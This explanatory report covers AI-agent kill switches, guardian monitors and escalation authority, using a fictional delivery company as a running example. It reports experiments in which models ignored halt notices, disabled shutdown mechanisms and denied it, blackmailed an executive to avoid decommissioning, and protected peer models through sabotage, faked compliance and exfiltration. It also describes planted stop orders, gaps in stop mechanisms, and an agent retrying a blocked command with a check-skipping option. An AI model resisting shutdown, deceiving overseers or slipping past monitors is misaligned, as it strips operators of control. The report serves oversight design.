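# Kill switches and escalation authority in multi-model AI systems: who may stop an AI agent, and how the people who decide can be deceived

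## What is a kill switch for an AI agent, and who is in the chain that can use it?

An AI agent is an AI model joined to a program that lets it do things such as run code, send messages or pay bills. Companies leave agents to work for hours without a person watching each step, and often use other models to monitor them. A kill switch is any means of stopping an agent quickly, from cutting its access to one tool to shutting down the servers it runs on.

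Kill switches are older than AI. Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that halt the process when conditions become dangerous, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026) starts from that comparison to explain to policymakers what an AI version would involve. The comparison is imperfect because "kill switch" suggests a single button, which a factory can have. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026), Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley says that for AI it is more an aspiration than a reality, while Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says a local cut-off is probably trivial, since someone can unplug a cable. Both can be right, because a model on one machine in an office can be unplugged, but a large AI system runs across many computers and, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before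 disaster strikes*, has no single plug to pull.

### The model and the program

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the documentation for its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own".

An AI agent runs as a loop between a model and an ordinary software program. The program sends the model a task and a list of tools, which are operations such as reading a file or running a command. The list also gives the format for requesting each tool. The model replies with a request that names a tool and fills in the details. The program carries out the operation and sends the result back to the model as more text. The model then makes its next request, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or something else ends the loop.

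Engineers often call this program a harness. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, Liu (2026) argues that the harness is a practical place to intervene because its settings determine which tools the agent has, which actions need approval and how far its access extends. These settings can be quite specific. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes users who let Claude read their calendar at any time but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

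To do anything of consequence, the program also needs credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account or a service. The model's text cannot open a mailbox without the program's password. As the legal scholar Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop*, even output that resists the model's own shutdown does nothing until the program executes it. Whoever controls the program can therefore stop the agent by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes. This is an outside stop, meaning one enforced by something the agent does not control. Typing "stop" to the model is not an outside stop, because the instruction is only more text, which the model may or may not follow.

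The company that uses an agent does not always run the program that carries out the agent's actions. When Claude searches the web or runs code with Anthropic's hosted tools, Anthropic's servers carry out the operation, and the customer usually sees it afterwards. The customer can leave these tools switched off but cannot inspect each use in advance. An agent with broad enough access may also find a way around a stop built outside it, and preventing that is harder than building the stop.

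### An example: Fennimore Parcels

Fennimore Parcels, a fictional delivery company, uses a coding agent to maintain its billing software. On Tuesday evening, an engineer asks the agent to find out why the monthly invoices take so long to produce and to fix the problem. The agent works through the night. Its program has credentials for the company's code and for a test server with made-up customers, but not for the live billing database.

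Fennimore uses a second model, the guardian, to read each action the agent requests before the program carries it out. The guardian can block the action, pause the agent and raise an alarm. Alarms go to a responder, the engineer on call that night. A reviewer, another engineer, approves or refuses each finished code change before it reaches the live system. A manager, the head of engineering, has authority over both engineers.

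At 2:10 a.m., after failing to reproduce the slowness with made-up customers, the agent asks to run a command that would copy 40,000 customer records from the live database to the test server. The command would use a database password from an old settings file. The engineer who set the task might have wanted this, since Fennimore's staff sometimes test on real records with permission, but it might also be the start of a data leak, and the command would look the same in both cases.

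| Who | What they have to go on | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task and the results so far | Its own work, if the model produces a request to check with someone or simply ends the task |
| Guardian | Each action, before it happens | That action, or the agent as a whole by pausing it |
| Responder | The alarm, and any logs they open | The agent: they can pause it, revoke its credentials or end its program |
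| Reviewer | The finished code change and the agent's description of it | The change, but nothing the agent did on the way to it |
| Manager | What the responder and the reviewer report | Every agent at Fennimore; the manager can also overrule a stop |

This path from the agent up to the manager is the oversight chain. Escalation means passing a decision along the chain, and stopping authority is the right to order a stop. The people in the chain see different things. If the guardian lets the copying through, the reviewer may open an excellent code change on Wednesday morning and have no reason to refuse it, even though 40,000 customers' details are on a poorly protected server. The reviewer can also see problems the guardian misses, such as a dozen small edits that each look fine but together break the invoices. The responder is asleep until the alarm sounds and depends entirely on the guardian.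 Anyone in the chain who relies on someone else's account to decide can be deceived by it, whether it comes from the agent or from an outsider using social engineering (getting access or approval by deception or pressure).

IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026) credits the consultancy Gartner with coining the term for the watching model. Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2028 two in five chief information officers would demand "Guardian Agents" to "track, oversee, or contain" the results of other agents' actions. Gartner (2025) then distinguished three uses: reviewers that check content, monitors that watch actions so that a person or another AI can follow up, and protectors that block actions or change permissions themselves. Fennimore's reviewer is a person, and its guardian is both a monitor and a protector. Gartner sells advice about this market, so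 its forecasts of rapid growth deserve some caution. IT Brew reported in March 2026 that, by Gartner's own estimate, businesses spent less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardians. Gartner's analysts also want controls over the guardians, including time-stamped logs that nobody can alter, because a supervising agent can introduce errors of its own.

### Blocking, pausing, revoking and shutting down

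The smallest stop is a block, in which the program refuses one request and the agent carries on with its task. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way in auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that replaces the user's approval of each action. The check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for another route. In one of Anthropic's examples, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, the agent tried again with an option that skips that check, and the guardian blocked the second attempt. If Fennimore's guardian refuses the copy command, the agent is still running and may well request the same records by some other means.

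A pause halts the agent but keeps its state (the conversation, the files, the half-done work) so that it can resume. The software company MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that lets an operator freeze a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's whole account, and later restore the agent to its previous state. At Fennimore, a pause at 2:10 would lose a few hours of work on slow invoices. It would not halt a copying job that the agent had already launched on the database server, because that job runs independently of the agent.

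Revoking access leaves the program running and the model producing requests, but the services that receive those requests refuse them. The "kill switch" from Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, works this way. No alarm triggers it automatically, so an administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorises it. The agent can then obtain no new tokens, the digital passes that services accept in place of a password. Tokens issued earlier may keep working until they expire, depending on how each service checks them. In Fennimore's case, someone must also change the password in the old settings file. That password was never the agent's, so it could remain valid even if the responder revoked every credential the company had issued to the agent.

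Shutting down an agent means ending its program or switching off the machines it runs on. This is the most thorough way to stop an agent, but it also causes the most disruption to others. According to MuleSoft, on most platforms it also shuts down every healthy agent running alongside the faulty one. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest looking for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident and finding out who controls it, since that may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. Fennimore rents both its model and its servers, so two other companies could also cut off its agent.

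Even a thorough stop can be unsafe. Perez compares agents with chemical plants, where the running process controls heat and pressure that an abrupt halt can release. A stopped agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent. If Fennimore's responder ends the program while the agent is halfway through rearranging the billing tables, the shutdown may corrupt the invoices. The responder needs to bring the system to a safe state, in which it does no further harm, including through unfinished tasks.

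### False stops and missed stops

A false stop halts a system that was doing no harm. Fennimore has one if the guardian pauses the agent even though the engineer had permission to use live records. A missed stop is a failure to halt a system that was doing harm. Fennimore has one if the copying goes through when nobody had given permission.

Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other, because harmless and harmful actions can look alike. Suppose the guardian gives each action a suspicion score and steps in when the score reaches a threshold that Fennimore chooses. With a low threshold, the guardian catches more of the harmful actions, but also many harmless ones that resemble them. Raising the threshold lets more of both through.

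Anthropic measured this trade-off in tests of the Claude Code guardian. According to a summary of the results by the technology site gu-log (2026), the guardian's first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions in a sample of 10,000 from real use. The full guardian, whose later checks can clear what the first stage has flagged, reduced that to 0.4%. But the share of overstepping it missed rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases, and the share of data smuggling it missed rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts. The 52 cases are a small sample, and 17% of them is about nine, but the miss rate rose in both tests. It is still easy to see why a company would accept more misses in return for fewer false stops. If Fennimore's agent requests 2,000 actions in a night, a false-stop rate of 8.5% means 170 interruptions, while a rate of 0.4% means eight, which is few enough for a responder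 to look at.

Better information could reduce both kinds of error. If the guardian could check whether the engineer had permission to use live records, it could tell the two versions of the 2:10 request apart. Another approach is to accept the same number of false stops but make each one less disruptive. MuleSoft, which has a product to sell, argues that when an operator can undo a stop at once, a false alarm delays the agent by only a few seconds, so it becomes reasonable to act on suspicion alone. This argument is more convincing for an agent tuning a report than for one in the middle of a payment run. Gartner (2026) advises companies to begin with guardians that only raise alerts, and to phase in ones that act. This avoids automatic false stops while the company learns how good the guardian is, but every real stop has to wait for a person.

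Much simpler machines present the same dilemma. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority long avoided publicising the emergency buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

### Perez's four questions about any stop

Perez's complaint about the phrase "kill switch" is that it makes stopping sound mechanical and all-or-nothing, when most of the difficulty lies in who may act and on what grounds. He breaks the problem into four questions:

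- What can technically be stopped, where, how fast, and with what damage on the side? (He calls these technical affordances.)
- Who may stop it, under what conditions and over whose objection? (Interruption authority.)
- What evidence is enough to justify stopping? (Epistemic triggers.)
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop? (Epistemic standing.)

The escalator has a stop button that anyone may press, the danger is in plain view, and no expertise is needed. At Fennimore, only the technical question has a clear answer, since the responder can pause the agent within seconds. Company rules determine whether an on-call engineer may halt billing work that the manager wants done by the end of the month, but Fennimore may not have written any. It is also unclear whether one odd command is enough evidence to pause the agent. The engineer who set the task knows best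 what it allowed, but is asleep and can't be consulted right away.

In practice, the technical means to stop an AI system and the authority to use it do not always exist together. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and examined the cases in which a stop had been possible but nobody made one. Where the harm came through information or money, as with deepfakes and fraud, someone could usually have intervened but nobody had clear authority to. Cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means.

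In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The company had the ability to cut access, but it and the government disagreed about what evidence could justify doing so and who should have the last word on whether the models were safe.

Unlike an escalator, an agent supplies some of the evidence used to decide whether to stop it. If Fennimore's responder asks the agent at 2:15 why it is seeking the customer records, it will give a fluent answer that may or may not be true. Perez cites experiments in which models disabled their oversight and then denied it.

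## Where can a running system be stopped, and can it get around the stop?

Fennimore's responder can pause the agent at 2:15 a.m. with one command, but this pauses only the program that Fennimore runs. The model runs on another company's computers, a third company owns the servers, and a copying job may already be running on the database machine. Perez describes six places where someone could stop an agent like this one. Several parties control these places, and a stop at any one of them leaves some part of the system unstopped.

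### The six places, and what survives a stop at each

The first place to stop a running system is the model. Its provider can stop it from generating output, for instance by closing Fennimore's account, and the agent then makes no new requests. Requests it has already made still go ahead, so a job like copying the customer records can finish without any more output from the model.

Fennimore controls most of the connections between the agent's program and its tools, and cutting one can be very precise. For example, the responder could block all traffic from the agent to the live database but leave it access to the test server. The model and the program would still be running with the task unfinished, and the program might retry the request, pick another tool or send the work by a different route. This can happen without the agent resisting the stop, since programs routinely retry failed requests.

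Fennimore, or the cloud company that rents it the machine, can also shut down the server that runs the agent's program. That ends the loop between model and program, but anyone with a copy of the program and its settings can start it again elsewhere. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it stops, which would undo the responder's work within seconds unless they turned that feature off first.

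The model runs on other machines, usually its provider's. If the provider turns those machines off, the model stops responding for every customer who shares them, but Fennimore's program keeps running with any tool requests it has already received. If Fennimore's engineers have set up a backup model from a second provider, the program may switch to it.

The model's servers do their calculations on specialised chips, which a chip maker or a regulator can withhold. But today's export controls govern who may acquire a chip, and Perez found none that stops a chip already in operation. The last of the six places is the power supply, which the electricity company or the data centre can cut. Cutting it stops only the equipment on that supply, and may also corrupt the logs that would show what the agent did.

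Perez's list does not set an order for shutting down, and the order can matter. Fennimore's responder would do better to block the database and save the logs before ending the program than to pull the power and look for the logs afterwards.

For systems in which several agents work at once, Perez adds another place to intervene, the channel through which the agents communicate. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, this channel was a shared store of software components that the agents were supposed to read but not change. Closing such a channel stops agents from sharing what they have found, but each one can still carry on alone. The operator also has to know that the channel exists before closing it, which is hard when the agents have created it from something meant for another purpose.

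No stop at any of these places reverses what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending emails, making payments or changing records. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Halting it saves whatever it has not yet sold, but unwinding the completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. In another of his scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from a country's desalination plants, and the water supply takes days to recover after someone stops the agent. If Fennimore's agent had emailed wrong invoices to 600 customers, the best anyone could do would be to apologize to them. For actions like these, a stop works fully only if it comes before the program carries out the request. Perez therefore wants permissions and checkpoints that limit what an agent can do, as well as ways of halting it.

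### Matching the stop to the incident

A stop at any of these levels can be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that a network operator can block one internet address or disconnect many, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader stops disrupt more people who have done nothing wrong.

If a criminal misuses a commercial model through an ordinary customer account, the provider knows which account it is, so Feldgoise and colleagues suggest fairly narrow measures: filtering the customer's internet address, restricting access to the model, blocking the program that drives it, or disconnecting particular chips. An agent that has escaped from a closed test environment without its operator noticing is much harder to deal with, because narrow measures need a known target and nobody yet knows where the agent is running or whose credentials it holds. Feldgoise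 and colleagues expect such a case to need several broader stops at once, coordinated across organisations.

Coordination of this kind has been difficult before. Antivirus companies, service providers and the organisations that register web addresses formed a coalition against the Conficker worm, a malicious program that spread across the internet from November 2008. Each member controlled part of the remedy, and any of them could have left. Perez quotes a participant's recollection that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

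Feldgoise and colleagues also want someone to verify that a stop has worked. At Fennimore, even if the word "paused" appears beside the agent's name, the responder has to check the database server, where the copying job would still be running, and the test server, where the records would be arriving.

The two commercial products from the previous section both act on the connections between an agent and its tools. Okta's switch stops the agent from getting new tokens, but an administrator has to revoke the existing ones separately and could easily forget to. Okta tells customers who need a fast response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for the person on call. It plans automatic triggers but has not released any, so how quickly the agent is stopped depends on how quickly a person notices the alert and follows the steps.

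According to Axios, MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch also blocks the credentials that a frozen agent needs to reach its goal. MuleSoft says the order stays in force even if the agent tries to evade it. That is the vendor's own claim, and it holds only if the agent cannot reach its tools without going through MuleSoft. Neither product acts on the model itself or can withhold a credential it does not manage. An agent that has picked up a password from an old settings file could use it to bypass MuleSoft.

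### Chips that run only with permission

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that stop working unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. In the design that Perez describes, a security module lets the chip run only while it has a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. This is the only one of the stops that takes effect when nobody acts. Process plants often work the same way, so that losing power or a control signal puts the process into its safe state.

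How well this works depends on the length of the licence. If a licence lasts a week, a runaway system may keep running for up to a week. If it lasts an hour, every customer on those chips depends on an unbroken connection to whoever issues the renewals, and a fault in that connection would stop thousands of harmless systems.

Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that the think tank thought they would need stronger protection against sophisticated tampering. Countries with access to the chips would also have to agree to build the mechanism into all the most advanced ones, since otherwise a developer could buy chips without it. Even then, Perez observes, much depends on who decides whether to renew a licence and what evidence they have. If the only evidence comes from the company that wants to keep its system running, the renewal could become a formality.

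### Asking the agent to stop

All of these are outside stops, which do not need the agent's cooperation. Asking the agent to stop takes less effort, causes less disruption and lets it finish tidily, so it would be useful to know how often agents comply.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested the Recuse Signal, a standard notice that a server can send to any agent that connects to it. Like the file website owners use to ask search engines' crawlers to stay away, the notice cannot be enforced. One form is a request not to begin, and another is a request that a working agent halt, issue no further commands and report what it has done.

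For the halt experiment, Munirathinam had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, check a server's disk space, memory and running programs. The halt notice arrived after the agent's first or second command, either attached to the command's output or as a separate message in the conversation. None of the 40 agents stopped. The 20 that received the notice in command output never mentioned it. All 20 that received it as a message reported it correctly but still finished the health check, running about two and a half more commands on average.

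Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials on the same set-up, so the result does not hold for every model. Munirathinam concludes that such requests work better before a task begins than during it, because four models withdrew in 66 of 80 trials when the server asked them not to start. Gemini was again an exception, withdrawing in only 11 of 20 trials at the start, compared with 16 of 20 during the task.

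Munirathinam then moved the stop from the model to the program around it. The program scanned each result for the halt notice and ended the loop when it found one, before the model had another turn. This worked in all 120 trials across six models. On the same task, the models left to themselves stopped in 28 of 120 trials (23%). The perfect score is unsurprising because the program was written to exit on the notice, and Munirathinam presents it as a check on the engineering. It is more informative that the models took 195 further actions after a halt notice when nothing enforced it. The enforced stop cannot catch an agent that runs outside the program doing the scanning.

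More recent models comply much more often, at least when they can verify who is asking. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cut off recordings of agents at work partway through, inserted a stop request and recorded what a model did next. Its 63,000 tests covered seven models, three collections of software tasks and six kinds of request, ranging from a plain order to stop to a warning that the budget was nearly spent. Each model could check a digital signature to find out whether the request came from its real operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on one collection, 1.4% on another and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

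Biyani and colleagues also ran smaller tests in which the models had no way to check a request. In some, they planted a false stop order in a file or database result that the agent would read. The right response was to ignore the order. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check available | Obeyed a planted stop order |
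|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models face the trade-off between false stops and missed stops. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every genuine request, but it also obeyed most of the planted ones, so anyone who could insert text into its files could probably stop it. Anthropic's Fable 5 obeyed only one of the planted requests, but it ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check available, Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request in this collection. Much of the apparent resistance in the third column may therefore be reasonable suspicion of an anonymous message.

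Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not stop, so suspicion does not explain every failure. In the collection built from real developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after a successful check. Many of the models' explanations concerned unfinished work. Kimi K3 treated one budget warning as a reason to hurry rather than an order to stop, and responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

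In most of the failures on the two benchmark collections, the model issued its next command without refusing to stop. A guardian that checked only for an open refusal or a request for delay would miss most of these failures, so Fennimore's responder should judge compliance by whether the commands stop.

These tests measure one response to one request, and the commands that the models proposed never ran. The tests also don't cover a more worrying case that Biyani and colleagues raise themselves, in which an agent would get a perfect score by persuading its operator never to ask for a shutdown.

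### Stop messages for other people's agents

Sometimes the person who wants to stop an agent controls none of the six places. For example, if a stranger's agent is searching a website for personal details, the site's owner can change only the pages. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) tested whether text on a page could halt such an agent. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, has 550 harmful requests covering eight kinds of misuse, including harassment and collecting personal information. They put a stop message in the second page each agent opened and counted how many agents halted immediately, excluding those that had already refused the task.

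The best of four kinds of message halted an average of 47% of the remaining agents across thirteen combinations of model and set-up, and 98% in one combination. A plain legal warning that cited computer-misuse laws halted 23% on average. The messages did far worse when operators had told their agents in advance to ignore such messages, with the best one halting 16%. A determined criminal would presumably give that instruction, so the method works least well against the agents a website owner most needs to stop.

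The messages also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. Without any message, an agent running on GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 harmless tasks. With the most effective message on the page it completed 22%, and with a blunt order to stop it completed fewer than 1%. A shop that put such a message on its checkout page would turn away customers who use agents to shop. Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as those for exporting data in bulk. This would reduce false stops, but the message would be no better at distinguishing harmful agents from harmless ones. The halting rates are upper limits because the experiment ensured that every agent read the message, while on the open web an agent might never open the page.

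### Would an agent have a reason to interfere?

In most of these experiments, the models ignored a stop but did not try to disable it. A separate line of theory is about when an agent would have a reason to disable one.

Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) is about systems that learn by trial and error from rewards. Repeated interruptions by an operator affect the rewards such a system collects, so it also learns from the interruptions. According to Perez's summary, the system can learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them, and only some learning algorithms can be made safe in this respect.

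In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who also worked on *ShutdownMod*, considers agents with settled preferences. He looks for one that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first of Thornley's theorems, and a simplified version shows why these requirements are hard to meet together.

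Suppose someone will press the shutdown button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can interfere to lower that probability to f. Let U be the value the agent places on what happens if it keeps running, and P the value it places on what happens if it is shut down. Interfering raises the agent's expected value by (g − f) × (U − P). If U is greater than P and interfering has no downside, an agent that maximises expected value will interfere, however slight its preference for running. If P is greater than U, similar reasoning leads it to press the button itself. It would leave the button alone only if it valued the two outcomes exactly equally.

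Thornley's proof uses six assumptions that are weaker than assuming the agent maximises expected value, for example that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. Another is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. He also distinguishes what an agent wants in general from what it wants once someone has made a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. An agent with similar preferences might prefer to keep working and still stop on request.

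Giving software such preferences is another problem. Perez cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of values cannot express the rule that disobeying a shutdown order is never permissible, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The designer instead has to rank obeying the order above every other goal. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposes an agent whose main goal is to be switched off. It does useful work as a second-best goal until it is capable enough to escape its controls, and then uses that ability to shut itself down. As Perez points out, this helps only if the developers treat the shutdown as a warning and stop building stronger systems.

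### How often do agents resist in practice?

The theorems describe idealised agents, and experiments can test whether present-day models resemble them. Thorstad and Perez both discuss tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite being told to allow the shutdown. Perez also describes an Anthropic experiment in which models in a simulated company learned that they were about to be decommissioned. Five leading models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs.

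Thorstad accepts that such results show resistance in some situations but thinks they support weaker conclusions than people have drawn. The shutdown tests involved no serious harm and only one kind of task, and researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that operators should make their stop requests clear and give reasons for them, and that there is still no evidence of resistance in a catastrophe. His criticism of the broader claim is fair, but a company with an agent in its billing system already has a problem if the model sometimes needs a better explanation before it stops.

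In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave 21 agents realistic workplace situations in which nobody asks for anything harmful and a safe course is always open. In one, an overwhelmed hospital needs patient summaries faster, and one of the agent's tools could send the records to an outside service. A second model judged that the agents did something risky in 20.9% of situations on average. Perez highlights the rate in situations involving a threatened shutdown or restriction, which was 15.8%, compared with 26.0% in those that tempted an agent to save effort.

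The 15.8% is the share of shutdown-related situations in which an agent took a risky action, such as deceiving someone or exposing private data, not the share of agents that refused to shut down. The researchers had built a temptation into every situation. The figure is much lower than the blackmail rates, but it is still weak evidence of how often an agent at a company like Fennimore would resist on a normal night. Perez says nobody has a real-world rate. He adds that models in staged dilemmas often suspect a test, which could distort the results in either direction. A model might behave better because it thinks it is being watched, or worse because it thinks the situation is fictional.

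An operator can decide where to put the stop without settling this question. Perez recommends that the agent have no power to decide whether it must obey a stop order, or to disable the mechanism that carries the order out. Fennimore could break this rule by accident. Its agent has credentials for the company's code, so if the guardian's settings are stored in the same place, an ordinary edit by the agent could change what the guardian blocks. The settings need to be stored somewhere the agent's credentials don't give it access to.

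Independent stops are also software, so they have flaws. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found a malicious program, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The attackers were people, but a sufficiently capable agent could look for the same kind of weakness.

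### When the guardian is also a model

At Fennimore the guardian is itself a model, so the stop may depend on one model's willingness to act against another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested this willingness in eight models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In one test, according to *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026), a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI. The models received only information about their past dealings with the other AI, and no instruction to protect it.

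All eight models acted to protect another model in at least some tests. They put deliberate errors into their answers, disabled shutdown processes, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, and tried to copy the other model to outside servers. The highest rate in any condition was 99%. The behaviour was stronger towards models that had been cooperative, but also appeared towards uncooperative ones. The models also resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present.

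The researchers are unsure why this happens. According to Fortune (2026), they suggest that the models may be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. For anyone who relies on a guardian, the cause matters less than how closely the guardian's situation matches the experiments. A guardian that has read an agent's work all night has the same kind of history with it that the experiments gave the models. But the experiments tested shutdown, and a pause that keeps the agent's state might provoke much less of this behaviour. The models also weren't doing a guardian's job, which is to judge actions one at a time.

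Fennimore could reduce the risk by having ordinary software, rather than the guardian, pause the agent whenever the guardian's suspicion score passes the threshold. But a guardian inclined to protect the agent could still report a low score. A fixed rule in the program that bars the agent from the live database does not depend on any model's judgement, but it covers only the actions that someone at Fennimore anticipated.

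## When should an automated guardian stop an agent without asking?

Fennimore relies on its guardian to catch what its fixed rules miss, so someone has to decide what the guardian may do by itself. At 2:10 a.m., it could pause the agent immediately or wake the responder and let the agent continue until they answer. The better choice depends on how likely the action is to be harmful, how bad an unnecessary pause or a missed harmful action would be, and how much of the damage would happen before the responder answers.

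### How a guardian reaches a decision

When Fennimore's agent requests an action, the program holds the request and sends the guardian a copy. Along with the command, the guardian usually gets context, which may include the original task, the agent's earlier actions and their results, and the reasoning the model wrote before making the request. The task may show whether the engineer allowed the copying. The reasoning can reveal an intention that the command doesn't show, but it can also contain a convincing excuse.

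The guardian then turns what it has read into a score. Some guardians apply simple rules, such as a high score for any command that sends customer data outside the company. Others are language models that follow written instructions and reply with a rating. The program compares the score with thresholds that the company has chosen. Fennimore's might look like this:

| Score out of 100 | What the program does |
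|---|---|
| Below 20 | Carries out the action and logs the score |
| 20 to 49 | Blocks the action and lets the agent continue |
| 50 to 79 | Pauses the agent and pages the responder |
| 80 or more | Revokes the agent's credentials, ends its program and pages the responder |

The thresholds are guesses until someone checks the scores against the outcomes of past actions. Fennimore would have to count how many actions with scores near 50 turned out to be harmful. If 3 in 100 were, a score of 50 means a 3% chance of harm, not a 50% chance.

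Anthropic now runs a guardian that stops agents without human approval. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the classifier the company built afterwards, a model that detects attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An automatic stop is about as easy to justify here as it could be, because losing a test run does little harm and an escaped model may attack strangers' computers.

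Many guardians review an agent's actions only after the agent has carried them out. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls this offline monitoring. It can reveal a problem and limit further damage, but it can't block the action that raised the alarm.

### The rule for stopping

Let p be the probability that an action is really harmful, L the loss if the guardian lets a harmful action through, and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Letting the agent continue has an expected cost of pL. Stopping it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, since the stop is a mistake only if the action was harmless. Stopping is cheaper when

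pL > (1 − p)C

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the guardian should stop the agent when

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed stop costs 99 times as much as a false one, a guardian should stop the agent when the chance that it needs stopping exceeds 1%. A guardian that follows this rule may be wrong in almost 99 of every 100 stops and still save the company money.

The 1% threshold applies when a stop would prevent the whole loss. If a stop would prevent only a third of it, because a copying job is already running on another machine, L in the formula falls to a third of its value. The threshold then rises to about 3%, so the guardian needs stronger evidence to justify stopping the agent.

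The rule also leaves out the option of asking someone. Let A be the cost of asking, and d the fraction of the loss that happens before the person answers. If the person always decides correctly, asking has an expected cost of A + pdL. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a false stop costs Fennimore $1,000, a data leak costs $100,000 and waking the responder costs $50. The cheapest choice at each value of p is then:

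| Damage done before the responder answers | Let the agent continue | Ask | Stop without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | p below 0.05% | 0.05% to 95% | above 95% |
| Half | p below 0.1% | 0.1% to 1.9% | above 1.9% |
| All | p below 1% | never | above 1% |

Stopping without asking is therefore justified mainly by the damage the agent could do during the wait. If the program can hold the suspicious request until the responder answers, asking is better at almost every level of suspicion. But when the records will be gone within seconds, the $50 spent on asking is wasted because the answer will come too late to save them.

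But holding a request also costs money. If the responder sleeps through the page and the agent sits idle until morning, A includes a night of lost work. Once A reaches $1,000, the cost of a false stop, asking is never cheaper than stopping. The responder may also decide wrongly, which makes asking less valuable than it appears in the table.

### Why most alarms are false

Because harmful actions are rare, even an accurate guardian can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its guardian catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. On an average day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are correct.

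Whether the guardian should stop an agent at every alarm depends on how much a missed stop costs compared with a false one. If a missed stop costs 1,000 times as much, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A 0.9% chance is well above that threshold, and the company would pay for 1,000 false stops to avoid losses equal to the cost of 9,000. If a missed stop costs only 10 times as much, the threshold rises to 1/11, or about 9.1%, and paying for the same 1,000 false stops would avoid losses equal to the cost of only 90.

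In the second case, catching more of the harmful actions would hardly help. Even if the guardian caught all 10, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. To make automatic stops worthwhile, the company would have to get false alarms below 90 a day, or less than 0.009% of harmless actions. The Claude Code guardian described earlier wrongly flagged 0.4%, about 44 times that rate.

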